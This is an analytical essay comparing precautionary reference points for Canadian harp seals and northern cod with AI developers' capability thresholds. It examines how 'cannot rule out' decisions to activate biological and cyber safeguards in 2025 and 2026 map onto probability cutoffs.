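The growth rule allows only about half the catch that the recovery rule does, even though growth sounds like a more modest goal. This is partly because its cutoff is higher and partly because the two rules define success differently. About a fifth of the simulated populations start above 4.80 million. Under the recovery rule, these populations can shrink and still count as successes if they finish above the PRP, but under the growth rule they can't. The drop from 253,000 to 134,000 therefore reflects more than the stricter cutoff.

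Because the growth rule has no reference level, it also avoids any argument over how to estimate K. Its weakness is that it sets no target population. Growth of 0.1% a year would satisfy it, and at that rate the population would take about 80 years to grow from 4.42 to 4.80 million.

The shrinking-ice scenario extends the decline in ice cover since 1980 through the projection period, to represent a future with very high greenhouse gas emissions. The team calls this a worst case, but says it matches the decline observed between 1980 and 2015. The scenario reduces the highest catch by 18% under the revised recovery rule and by 35% under the growth rule. The age of the seals in the catch matters more than the ice, since lowering the share of young seals from 95% to 50% reduces the allowed catch by more than half.

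Two inputs also changed together in the US limit on seal deaths. The limit is 121,800 a year with the standard maximum growth rate for seals (12% a year) and a safety factor of 0.5. The harp seal model estimates the maximum growth rate at 15%. Under Canada's revised guidelines, a stock-specific rate above the standard one also raises the safety factor to 0.75. With both changes, the limit becomes 228,400. Van de Walle and colleagues attribute the whole difference of 106,600 to the three extra points of growth, but the higher growth rate alone would add only about 30,000, and the higher safety factor alone would add about 61,000. The rest comes from multiplying the two increases together. The team recommends the lower limit because the 15% reflects the years from 1980 to 1995, when hunting was lighter and the ice was good.

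### Cutoffs and catches near the limit reference point

Canadian fisheries managers once asked how many seals it would take to support a given hunt for 15 years without falling below the LRP, which was then 2.5 million. Hammill and Stenson (2013), in *A Discussion of the Precautionary Approach and its Application to Atlantic Seals*, answered with simulations. They reduced a model population quickly with several years of extremely heavy hunting, then held the catch constant and checked how often the population stayed above the LRP. Nine-tenths of the catch consisted of young seals. The populations needed, in millions, were:

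| Yearly catch | Birth rates stay low, 85% probability | Birth rates stay low, 95% probability | Birth rates recover, 85% probability | Birth rates recover, 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 200,000 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 300,000 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 400,000 | 7.05 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Hammill and Stenson conclude that accepting an 80% probability instead of 95% lowered the population needed by 500,000 to 600,000 seals, but the lowest probability in their detailed results is 85%. Going from 95% to 85% reduces the population needed by about that many in most cases, and by a million in one. The assumption about births usually has a larger effect. At a 95% probability, the population needed is 0.6 to 1.4 million smaller if birth rates recover as crowding eases than if they stay at the low levels of the preceding five years.

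These results fit poorly with the current advice. In the 2013 simulations, 4.4 million seals could not support even 100,000 catches a year with a 95% probability of staying above the LRP. The 2025 advice allows 222,000 a year with the same mix of ages. The two models differ greatly. The earlier one used a K of 12 million instead of 6.9 million, and its simulated populations had just undergone years of extreme hunting, which Hammill and Stenson acknowledge affects the result. Still, changing the model affected the allowable catch more than changing the cutoff did, across the cutoffs they tried.

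Fisheries and Oceans Canada chose the PRP with the LRP in mind. It wanted the PRP high enough that the stock would have about a 95% probability of staying above the LRP. If the model is right, the 80% requirement at the PRP is by far the stricter of the two. The PRP is 7/3 of the LRP. On a logarithmic bell curve, a projection can pass the 80% test at the PRP and fail a 95% test at the LRP only if its standard deviation is above

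ln(7/3)/(1.645 − 0.842) ≈ 1.05,

which is more than ten times that of the 2024 estimate. Nearly all the protection comes from the distance between the reference levels.

That distance is useful mainly when the model is wrong, as an earlier test showed. In *A preliminary evaluation of the performance of the Canadian management approach*, Hammill and Stenson (2010) ran two models side by side. One represented the real population, in which poor ice killed 20% of pups every year before the hunt began. The other represented the scientists' assessment, which left out those deaths and determined the quotas. Every five years, they updated the assessment with a new pup count from the simulated real population and set a new quota.

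The first quota was 575,000 seals a year. The next was 200,000, and then the hunt closed for ten years, reopened for five and closed again until the simulation ended in 2059. The quotas were supposed to leave an 80% probability that the population would stay above the PRP, which was then 4.1 million. The "real" population fell to about 3 million anyway, so the rule failed to keep the stock healthy. The population did not fall much further, and by 2059 it had only about a 2.5% chance of being as low as the LRP, so the rule probably prevented serious harm.

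Requiring quotas to work for longer did not reliably fix the problem. With a 10-year requirement, the first quota fell to 400,000 and the hunt stayed open until 2040. With a 20-year requirement, hunters took more seals in total, the hunt closed in 2034, and the lower end of the 95% interval dropped below the LRP by 2055. After further tests with the same hidden deaths, Stenson and Hammill concluded that a 70% reference level with an 80% cutoff did not appear to be "overly cautious", but they wanted more simulations before choosing the best level.

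The range of defensible reference levels is wide too. In 2013 Hammill and Stenson applied the rules of several fisheries bodies to the same seals, assuming a K of 10 million and a current population of 7 million, the largest on record. The LRP was 1.5 million under New Zealand's rules, 2.1 million under the seal strategy, 2.4 million under Canada's general fisheries policy, 3.0 million under Australia's rules and 5.4 million under the International Whaling Commission's rules for commercial whaling. The population was above the precautionary level in every system except the whaling commission's, where that level was 7.4 million.

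Some scientists and managers elsewhere set the limit at the lowest population from which a stock has recovered. For harp seals that would be about 1.5 million, the level of the early 1970s. Hammill and Stenson rejected this option because conditions have changed. About 87% of mature females were pregnant then, compared with 20% to 30% in the years just before their study, so the stock might not recover from 1.5 million again.

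### Fixed numbers or percentages

The sealing industry wanted reference levels stated as fixed numbers of seals, arguing that these would be easier to understand. It had reason to be frustrated, because both the population estimates and the reference levels kept changing. In 2008 the department estimated that there were 5.6 million harp seals. It revised that 2008 figure to between 6.9 and 8.2 million a year later, 8.4 million in 2011 and 7.5 million by 2013. A survey had found more pups than expected, and scientists had replaced a model in which the population grew without limit with one in which crowding slowed growth. The PRP also changed, from a little under 4 million when the strategy began to about 5.8 million in 2011 and 4.9 million in 2013. Hammill and Stenson conceded that the levels had changed too quickly and "without proper discussion" of the reasons.

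They defended percentages with an invented example. A stock has a K of 12 million, a largest past population of 8 million and a current population of 7 million. Scientists then improve their model and lower all three estimates by 25%. In millions of seals:

| | Before the revision | After, with percentage levels | After, with fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current population | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
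| PRP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Margin above the PRP | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| LRP | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Margin above the LRP | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

With fixed levels, the stock drops into the Cautious Zone and managers have to cut the catch, even though the number of seals hasn't changed. The stock is still classed as healthy if the levels are percentages. Fisheries and Oceans Canada sided with its scientists and recommended percentages.

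The example works because the revision lowers all three numbers in the same proportion. If it had lowered only the estimate of the current population, the stock would have fallen below a PRP of 5.6 million under either system. Real revisions often change the numbers by different proportions. The previous harp seal assessment estimated the population's late-1990s peak at 6.6 million, and the 2024 assessment raised that estimate to 7.5 million. If the PRP had been 70% of the old peak, or 4.6 million, the 2024 stock would have had about a 67% probability of being below it, instead of 96%. Most of the apparent certainty under the 2003 version came from a new estimate of the population a quarter of a century earlier.

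The effect of replacing the largest past population with K was also hard to foresee. In 2013 Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned that the largest past population would nearly always be lower than K, so using it would be less cautious. By that reasoning, switching to K should have made the rule stricter. Instead the rule became more lenient, because for harp seals in 2024 the largest past population was higher than K. Van de Walle and colleagues explain that a population can exceed K for a time because K is an average over good and bad conditions.

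Setting the PRP as a percentage of K can also hide a real decline. A past peak changes only when scientists re-estimate it, but K can fall because the environment gets worse. If ice and food become scarcer and scientists base K on those poorer conditions, the PRP falls too, and a shrinking stock can stay in the Healthy Zone. The PRP would fall below the best estimate of 4.42 million seals if K dropped below 6.3 million, which is only 8% less than the current estimate of K and well within its credible interval.

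Lang and colleagues try to prevent this by recommending that scientists estimate K over the longest possible period while allowing for recent conditions. Under Canadian policy, K may come from a period of low productivity alone only when nobody expects better conditions to return, either naturally or through management. Climate change could eventually meet that condition. Keeping the old K would then also have a drawback, because the hunt might stay closed while managers waited for a population that the ice could no longer support. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the revised strategy does not address long-term changes in the ecosystem, and says it still has to work out which years to use when calculating reference levels.

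## Northern cod and the revision of its reference points

Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses the same three zones for northern cod, the Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, as for harp seals. In October 2023 the department's scientists lowered the stock's limit reference point (LRP) by about 60%. That moved the stock from deep in the Critical Zone to the Cautious Zone, and the next year the government reopened a commercial fishery it had closed in 1992.

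Fishing crews took 810,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1968. The stock fell by more than 90% in the early 1990s, and the 1992 moratorium put about 30,000 people out of work, according to the fisheries science website Sustainable Fisheries UW. A small inshore fishery continued in most years.

### The old limit and the new one

From 2010 the limit reference point (LRP) was the average spawning biomass (the total weight of mature fish) in the 1980s, the last period when the stock produced moderate numbers of young fish. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northern Cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2021* (2022) put the spawning biomass at 411,000 tonnes, or 52% of the LRP, which implies an LRP of about 790,000 tonnes. The stock had less than a 2% chance of reaching the LRP by 2022. According to the department's *Terms of Reference*, its policy was to keep catches as low as possible,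 and the law required a rebuilding plan, which officials were still writing when they called the 2023 review.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes a new model that begins in 1954 rather than 1983, because scientists added older landings and tagging records. They also added coastal surveys of juvenile cod and an index of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. The capelin index helps predict how many cod die of natural causes. The scientists tried to include harp seals, but could not separate the seals' effect from that of the environment.

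With the extra data, the scientists could estimate how the number of young fish depends on spawning biomass. From that they calculated BMSY, the spawning biomass that supports the largest sustainable catch, and set the LRP at 40% of it. Using the new model, they estimated the 2021 biomass at 368,000 tonnes, slightly below the earlier estimate but 1.16 times the new LRP. The probability that the stock was in the Critical Zone was 29%. The department stated that the stock's status had changed because the LRP was lower, not because there were more cod.

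Paul Regular, who leads the department's cod assessments, recommended against this choice. In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (2025), he preferred a limit based on the biomass that produces half the maximum number of young. BMSY assumes steady conditions, but cod growth, natural deaths and fishing patterns have all changed since 1954. In one version of the model, BMSY differed by about a million tonnes depending on which years Regular averaged. A limit set at 40% of BMSY would therefore differ by about 400,000 tonnes, more than the entire new LRP. Across three assumptions about natural deaths, the 40% level varied by about 260,000 tonnes and Regular's preferred limit by only 48,000. Participants in the review meeting chose BMSY because it also reflects how much spawning each young fish goes on to contribute, and because it fits national policy.

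### How much came from the level and how much from the fish

Dividing each published biomass by its published ratio to the LRP gives the LRP in tonnes:

| Estimate | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | LRP (tonnes) | Biomass ÷ LRP | Probability of being below the LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model and LRP | 411,000 | 790,000 | 0.52 | Over 99% |
| 2021, new model and LRP | 368,000 | 317,000 | 1.16 | 29% |
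| 2024 | 342,000 | 276,000 | 1.24 | 22% |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 259,000 | 2.02 | Under 1% |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 238,000 | 2.28 | Under 1% |

The first and last probabilities are calculated from the published intervals. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit reference point (LRP) as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, but the department's figures show it was about two and a half times as high. The intended meaning may have been that the new LRP was 40% of the old.

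The ratio of biomass to the LRP rose by a factor of 4.4 from the first row to the last. The biomass estimate grew by a factor of 1.3 and the LRP shrank by a factor of 3.3, so the lower LRP accounts for about four-fifths of the increase on a logarithmic scale. With the 2026 biomass and the old LRP, the ratio would be 0.69, still in the Critical Zone. With the 2021 biomass of 411,000 tonnes and the 2026 LRP, it would be 1.73, in the Cautious Zone. The lower LRP alone was enough to move the stock out of the Critical Zone, but the higher biomass estimate was also needed to reach the Healthy Zone, which now begins at twice the LRP.

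Part of the drop in the LRP came from revised estimates of past spawning biomass. Oceana Canada (2025), a conservation group, noted that the 2025 assessment put average spawning biomass in the 1980s at 609,000 tonnes. Under the old definition, that figure would have been the LRP, and the 2025 stock would have been at 86% of it. The revised estimates therefore account for about 180,000 tonnes of the fall from 790,000 to 259,000 tonnes, and the new definition accounts for about 350,000.

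The LRP has kept falling since 2023, although its definition has not changed again. BMSY depends on average conditions, so it falls when scientists add years with higher natural mortality. The department warned in 2024 that rising natural mortality would therefore make the same biomass look healthier, much as a falling K could for seals. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve more than the change in biomass justifies. If the LRP had stayed at 317,000 tonnes, the Healthy Zone would begin at 634,000 tonnes, and the 2026 estimate would be in the Cautious Zone.

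The biomass estimates have been unstable too. The department estimated the 2022 biomass at 462,000 tonnes in the 2024 assessment, 541,000 in 2025 and 284,000 in 2026. Before the last revision, scientists found that fishers were returning fewer tags than expected from the larger catches. They didn't know why, and removed all tagging data since 2020 from the model. The 2025 assessment found no growth in the stock since 2017, while the 2026 assessment found that it grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026.

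### The quotas and the upper reference level

The government reopened the fishery in 2024 with a quota of about 18,000 tonnes. That year's assessment had estimated a 42% chance that the stock would be in the Critical Zone by 2027 even with no fishing.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) gave a better outlook, putting spawning biomass at 2.0 times the LRP, with a probability of more than 99% that the stock was above the Critical Zone. Much of the increase over 2024 came from a correction to the 2024 estimate, which the new assessment raised from 342,000 to 444,000 tonnes. The 2023 survey had started up to four weeks early, when more cod than usual were probably still near shore, outside the survey's range.

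The minister then more than doubled the quota, to 38,000 tonnes. In *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025), the department said this plan had a "high probability (73%)" of keeping the stock above the Critical Zone. The 73% figure matches the assessment's projection to 2028 for a nearly identical catch, but on the assessment's scale a probability had to be at least 75% to count as high. The same projection gave a 71% chance that the stock would decline.

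Cod still had no upper stock reference (USR), the equivalent of the seals' PRP. Scientists set the LRP, but fisheries managers set the USR after consulting the industry and others. In July 2025, Schijns, a scientist at Oceana Canada, wrote in *Canada Needs a Reality Check on Northern Cod "Recovery"* (2025) that the department was considering two options far above the current biomass. One was 60% of the unfished biomass, and the other was the average biomass for 1954 to 1970, which Schijns put at about a million tonnes.

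In early September managers chose 80% of BMSY instead, according to Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025). This was then about 519,000 tonnes, 270,000 below the old LRP. The latest biomass estimate was 524,000 tonnes, 1% above the new level, which put the stock in the Healthy Zone.

The 2026 assessment gave the stock a 70% probability of being above the USR. On June 12, the department announced in *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) that cod were in the Healthy Zone for the first time since the moratorium. The new quota was about 59,000 tonnes, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, had asked the department to keep total catches at the previous year's level. It noted that the stock had at least a 60% probability of staying in the Healthy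 Zone under the larger quota.

### The dispute over the new levels

Conservation groups did not oppose the revision at first. Oceana Canada (2023) said it was encouraged by the new model, and Oceans North, in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), supported updating models as data came in. Their objections grew as quotas rose. Schijns wanted catches of around 13,000 tonnes in 2025. Oceans North accused the department of "lowering the goal posts" and warned that the word "healthy" could mislead seafood buyers. In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), Oceana Canada said the new status did not reflect a meaningful increase in cod.

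The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, had long wanted the reference point changed, as SeafoodNews reported in *FFAW Argues that Reference Point for Newfoundland Cod is Out of Date*. Its president, Dwan Street, told the radio station VOCM that the 2026 quota was "very sustainable" because it kept the harvest rate at 12%, according to *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone'* (2026). Carey Bonnell, an executive at the fishing company Ocean Choice International, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that returning to historical abundance was a misguided goal in a changed ecosystem, and that yearly assessments would let managers reverse course. In Labrador, a fishing company and the Nunatsiavut Government objected to how Ottawa had divided the quota increase, as Fagan (2026) reported in *Discontent Grows in Labrador Over Cod Fishery Expansion*.

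Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the department, defended the revision in the same set of interviews as Bonnell. He said that ocean conditions had made the old rebuilding target unattainable, and that the department had hesitated to reconsider it. Such conditions are a good reason to lower a target, but a weaker one for lowering a limit, which is supposed to mark where serious harm begins. A less productive stock is not obviously safe at a lower biomass. Rice's reasoning also differs from that of the 2023 review, which averaged conditions over the whole period since 1954 instead of accepting the recent ones as normal.

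Regular's analysis gives the revision better support. Even at the lowest biomass on record, the number of young per spawning fish did not clearly fall, which suggests that the old LRP was well above the point where the stock would struggle to replace itself. This supports a lower LRP but does not show that 40% of BMSY is the right level.

Oceana Canada's claim about the lack of growth depends on which estimates are compared. The main estimates in the 2025 and 2026 assessments differ by only 3%, but within the 2026 model, biomass grew by 21% in a year. Bonnell's confidence in yearly corrections has a similar weakness. Managers can correct a mistake only if they can see it, and the estimate for 2022 fell by almost half from one assessment to the next.

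### When the cutoff matters

The 2025 estimate of 524,000 tonnes had more than a 99% probability of being above the new LRP. It also had more than a 99% probability of being below the old one, if 790,000 tonnes is treated as exact. With both reference points this far from the estimate, no ordinary probability cutoff would have changed either result, and the outcome depended on which reference point was used.

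A bell curve fitted to the logarithm of the 2025 estimate shows which reference points are close enough to the estimate for the choice of probability cutoff to matter. If a reference point is known exactly, moving the cutoff between 5% and 95% could change the verdict only if the point is between about 420,000 and 650,000 tonnes. Both LRPs are outside that range, but the USR, at about 519,000 tonnes, is near the middle. Allowing for the uncertainty in BMSY, the stock had about a 52% probability of being above the USR in 2025. The 2026 model lowered the 2025 ratio from 2.02 to 1.89, which reduces that probability to about 41% and would put the 2025 stock back in the Cautious Zone. The probability of being above the LRP stayed over 99%.

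The cutoff also mattered just after the revision, when the stock was close to the new LRP. In November 2023 the department's Northern Cod Working Group (2023) reported a 71% probability that the stock had been above the LRP in 2021. Under the department's 50% rule, that was high enough to lift the legal requirement for a rebuilding plan. A rule requiring an 80% probability that the stock had left the Critical Zone would have kept it classified there in 2023 and in 2024, when the probability was 78%.

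An 80% standard would also have prevented cod from being classified as in the Healthy Zone in 2026. Even with no fishing, the department projects a 79% probability that cod will be in the Healthy Zone in 2029, so the stock could not meet the seals' 80% rule for healthy stocks over three years, let alone 15.

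## AI safeguards switched on because a threshold could not be ruled out

Canada's reference levels for seals and cod are numbers of animals or tonnes of fish. AI developers have defined their thresholds for dangerous capabilities in words, and they have no common unit for measuring how close a model is to one. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each took precautions over models that had not clearly crossed a threshold.

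### How the companies define dangerous ability

Each company publishes a safety framework that names capability thresholds and lists what the company will do when a model reaches one. The misuse thresholds describe "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone who wants to cause harm.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

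OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cover cyberattacks as well. When Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the three companies in July 2026, they used OpenAI's version of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. In short form, the thresholds are:

| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | What the company does |
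|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use known weapons | None | Screens requests, vets users who need exemptions, guards the model against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons | None | Extends those protections to more uses, advises policymakers on early detection |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale | Puts safeguards in place before release |
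| OpenAI, Critical | Enables experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or makes a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack | Also requires safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Adds security and safeguards, and reviews the remaining risk before release |

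The same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's, even when the thresholds are similar. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do, while Google DeepMind looks at how much harm it would add. Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

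Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026 without ever having settled on a threshold for them, but it still restricts cyber use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5 while it tried to reduce how many harmless requests its filters blocked. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats.

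Anthropic also recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This would require proof of safety, but the proof would concern harm rather than whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting this standard if its competitors don't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a governance research group, notes that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. The protections at the two weapons thresholds are still unilateral commitments.

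### The decisions of 2025

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed Anthropic to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the company could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed a threshold.

Claude Opus 4, released that month, was the first model that Anthropic could not show to be below the threshold, which at the time also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold, but that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the stronger set of safeguards.

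The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) came from virology tasks, attempts to get past the screening of DNA orders, probing by experts, and trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In one trial, participants scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with Opus 4. The scores were for written plans, and someone with a good plan would still have to make the weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modeling suggested that a user "might" be able to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

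Anthropic responded by adding classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ordinary safeguards because it had ruled out that this model needed stronger ones.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as High. Much of its evidence came from tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which are better at measuring what a model can explain than what a novice could do with its help. OpenAI trained the model to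 refuse dangerous requests, added automated monitors for biological content and said it would ban accounts that tried to misuse it. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

Google DeepMind acts when a model reaches an alert threshold, which is lower than the capability threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in the first half of 2025. The company judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, but thought it "possible" that a revision in the next few months would, and sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for biological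 and related weapons, and Google released it with extra safeguards as a precaution.

### How wide an early-warning margin has to be

A margin below the threshold has to cover both the growth in ability between tests and the error in the tests. Suppose ability had a scale on which the threshold was 100, and that it doubled every six months. A company that tested every six months would have to raise the alert at 50 even if its tests were perfect. If the tests had the larger error used earlier for seals (σ = 0.4) and the company wanted to act at a 5% probability of a crossing, it would have to raise the alert at about 26. Testing every three months would increase that figure to about 37.

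Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set a numerical margin of this kind. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold. In a review of the policy's first year on its website, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The new version of October 2024 also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, although a longer interval calls for a wider margin. By 2025 the policy described the required distance only as "sufficiently far away".

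### Which probabilities fit "cannot rule out"

A company that activates safeguards because it cannot rule out a crossing is following a proof-of-safety rule with no stated cutoff. If the phrase meant any probability above zero, no company could ever rule out anything. Anthropic did rule out a crossing for Sonnet 4, so its cutoff must be higher than that. At the other end, few people would call something "ruled out" if it had a 40% chance of being true. That leaves a cutoff of perhaps 1% to 25%, and by the formula for the best cutoff the choice within that range reflects very different views of the costs:

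| Safeguards go on once the probability of a crossing reaches | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |

The cutoff is the lowest probability at which a company would act, and its actual estimate for Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could have been far higher. A company could say "not definitively passed" or "no definitive evidence" even if it thought a crossing was 90% likely. Readers can't tell from the published wording whether the companies acted on a remote possibility or a near certainty.

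The harm from a false alarm has become easier to see since 2025, because safeguards against biological misuse also block legitimate biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). When a false alarm does less harm, weaker evidence is enough to justify safeguards. If a 20% cutoff was right before the change, and the harm from a false alarm fell in proportion to the blocks, the right cutoff afterward would be about 4%. This assumes that the looser filters prevent as much harm from misuse as the stricter ones did, which Anthropic has an interest in believing.

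### Anthropic's biology judgments in 2026

By 2026 the open question about Anthropic's strongest models was whether they had reached CB-2. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On September 1 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it either. Three weeks later it treated Opus 5.5 the same way, because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

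Mythos 5 seems unlikely to have passed the 2025 test, because Anthropic's judgment about it is much less clear than before, and such a model is not obviously "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to discuss in its periodic risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and believing something ordinarily means thinking it more likely than not. If the probability of a crossing were 30%, a company following the 2025 wording would act, while one following the 2026 wording could reasonably report that it didn't believe it had crossed the threshold. The change is easy to miss because neither text contains a number.

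In practice the gap was narrower, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and CB-2 mainly calls for extending protections to more uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

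The reference level had also changed. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 to what it considered a better match for the threat. Mowshowitz objects that the new definition counts only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. Under that definition, a model can greatly speed up a team that already has its experts without meeting the threshold. As with northern cod, the revision may be well founded, but it makes it hard to compare verdicts from before and after May.

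Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

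In the seven weeks between the two releases, the estimated labor saved rose by almost 80%, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic's verdict depends on giving more weight to feasibility and judgment than to labor saved, which is sensible for a threshold about replacing experts. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He expects some future model to overcome these failures all at once, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

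His doubt is reasonable given the evidence behind the verdict. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the earlier model, found that most of the case depended on models failing to give strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in tests run by people. Those weaknesses may share a cause, so one improvement in training could remove several at once. Tests with people are also slow and small, and MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. A margin based on past growth, such as an alert threshold, gives no protection against a jump in capability larger than the margin, but the expanded safeguards give some because they are already running when the jump comes.

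### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a test of whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks modeled the steps a laboratory takes to produce a virus from its genetic material.

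Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%; P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI help got people further through the intermediate steps.

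If the two activations of 2025 meant that ordinary novices could already make a virus with a chatbot's help, this trial is evidence that the activations were false alarms, because about 95% of the AI group did not finish. The result also suggests that high scores on written tests, which made up much of the case for switching on the safeguards, overstate what beginners can do in the lab.

The trial doesn't settle the matter, partly because so few people in either group finished. From the reported percentages, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with anything from AI help cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. If AI help had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

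The pooled estimate is more informative. A bell curve fitted to the logarithm of its interval gives about a 13% probability that AI help at least doubled success on a typical task. If "significantly help" means at least doubling success, that probability is low enough to rule out a crossing with a 20% cutoff, but not with a 5% cutoff.

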